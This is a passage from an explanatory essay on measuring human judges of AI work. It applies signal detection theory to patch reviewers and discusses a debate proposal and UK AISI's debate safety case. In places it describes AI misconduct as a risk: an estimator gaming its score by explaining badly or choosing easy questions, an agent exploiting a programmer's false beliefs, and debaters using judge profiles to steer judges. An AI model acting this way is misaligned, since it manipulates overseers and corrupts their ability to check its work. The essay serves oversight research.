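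Suppose ten programmers answer the question about sort(), and six are right. An estimator that knows only this overall rate predicts 0.6 for everyone and scores 0.24. Another estimator uses each person's record. It predicts 0.9 for six of them, of whom five are right, and 0.2 for the other four, of whom one is right. Its score is

(5 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 3 × 0.04)/10 = 0.162.

The individual records have reduced the error by about a third. Comparing the estimator with the overall rate is a stricter test than comparing it with a coin toss. It would expose a model like Soós and colleagues' simulated reader, which made about as many mistakes as real readers but often different ones.

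The system that estimates what an evaluator knows shouldn't also write the explanations she reads, because it could improve its score by predicting that she will fail and then explaining badly. Someone else should also choose the questions, because the estimator could pick ones where her answers are easy to predict.

### Scoring the judge

A good record doesn't show whether the programmer can judge patches. She may approve a harmful patch because she can't tell it from a sound one, or because she approves almost everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. A hit here means approving a sound patch, and a false alarm means approving a harmful one. The ability to tell them apart is

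d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If d′ is 0, she approves harmful patches as often as sound ones. Her leaning is c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)], which is negative if she tends to approve.

The table uses the approval rates from the earlier example with many shops, in which the copying patch is sound and the direct patch is harmful. The last row adds an invented group of hurried reviewers.

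| Reviewers | Approve copying patch | Approve direct patch | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know what sort() does | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Think it makes a copy | 70% | 95% | −1.12 | −1.08 |
| Both groups together | 85% | 44% | 1.19 | −0.44 |
| Know, but in a hurry | 98% | 50% | 2.05 | −1.03 |

The mistaken reviewers and the hurried ones lean towards approval about equally, but they need different help. The hurried reviewers can tell the patches apart and would do better if they were stricter about approving. The mistaken reviewers have a negative d′, so they prefer the harmful patch. Being stricter would make them reject more sound patches along with the harmful ones, so they need to learn what sort() does. The combined figure of 1.19 looks respectable and gives no sign that this second group exists.

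To measure d′, developers have to mix in a fair number of patches they already know are sound or harmful. With only ten sound patches, a reviewer might approve them all, and the z-score for a 100% approval rate is infinite, so analysts have to adjust it.

A proposal from 2025 would apply the method to debates. Judges would rate the truth of each smaller claim and give their confidence before choosing a winner, so that one debate supplies many trials. Besides d′, researchers would calculate meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. They would train one debater on data from psychology experiments to exploit common biases, and train a third system on the same data to flag claims that do so. The proposal has no results yet. In one version, the third system also withholds flagged claims from the judge, which gives it a great deal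 of power, since a false alarm could remove a claim she needs.

Measurements like these would help fill a gap in UK AISI's debate safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one makes four claims:

1. The AI system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies that the system is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest once in use.
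4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Human judges matter most for the second claim, and UK AISI treats their systematic errors as a weak point of the argument. Developers would have to show that judges are reliable on the questions that trained debaters steer them towards, not just on ordinary patches. None of the four claims covers what debaters may know about their judges, but debaters who have a judge's profile could steer that judge towards different questions. Developers should therefore measure judges' reliability again whenever they give debaters new information about them.

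### What the rules cost

A list of a programmer's false beliefs is sensitive. Her employer could use it to decide whom to promote, and expecting that would give her a reason to hide her mistakes from the agent. Deleting entries as soon as a patch is finished would protect her, but an auditor couldn't then find out whether the agent had exploited her false beliefs. One compromise is to keep the predictions and outcomes without her name and let only the auditor see the full entries, for a limited time, though removing her name doesn't protect her if she is the only programmer.

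Testing also takes time. With twenty patches a day and two one-minute questions for each, she would spend 40 minutes a day on them. OpenAI warns that asking for too many confirmations can train users to approve everything automatically, and frequent test questions might have the same effect. Limiting compulsory tests to patches that could do serious harm reduces this risk, but she would then face no compulsory test on a harmful patch that looks routine.

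Splitting the agent in two also has a drawback, because the copy that answers without the profile may lack information it needs, such as the programmer's remark last week about the courier's software. A filter meant to pass on what she has said about the code and hold back what she believes would not always separate the two. For example, the remark "the panel can run at noon, the array won't change" both describes the code and reveals her mistake about sort().
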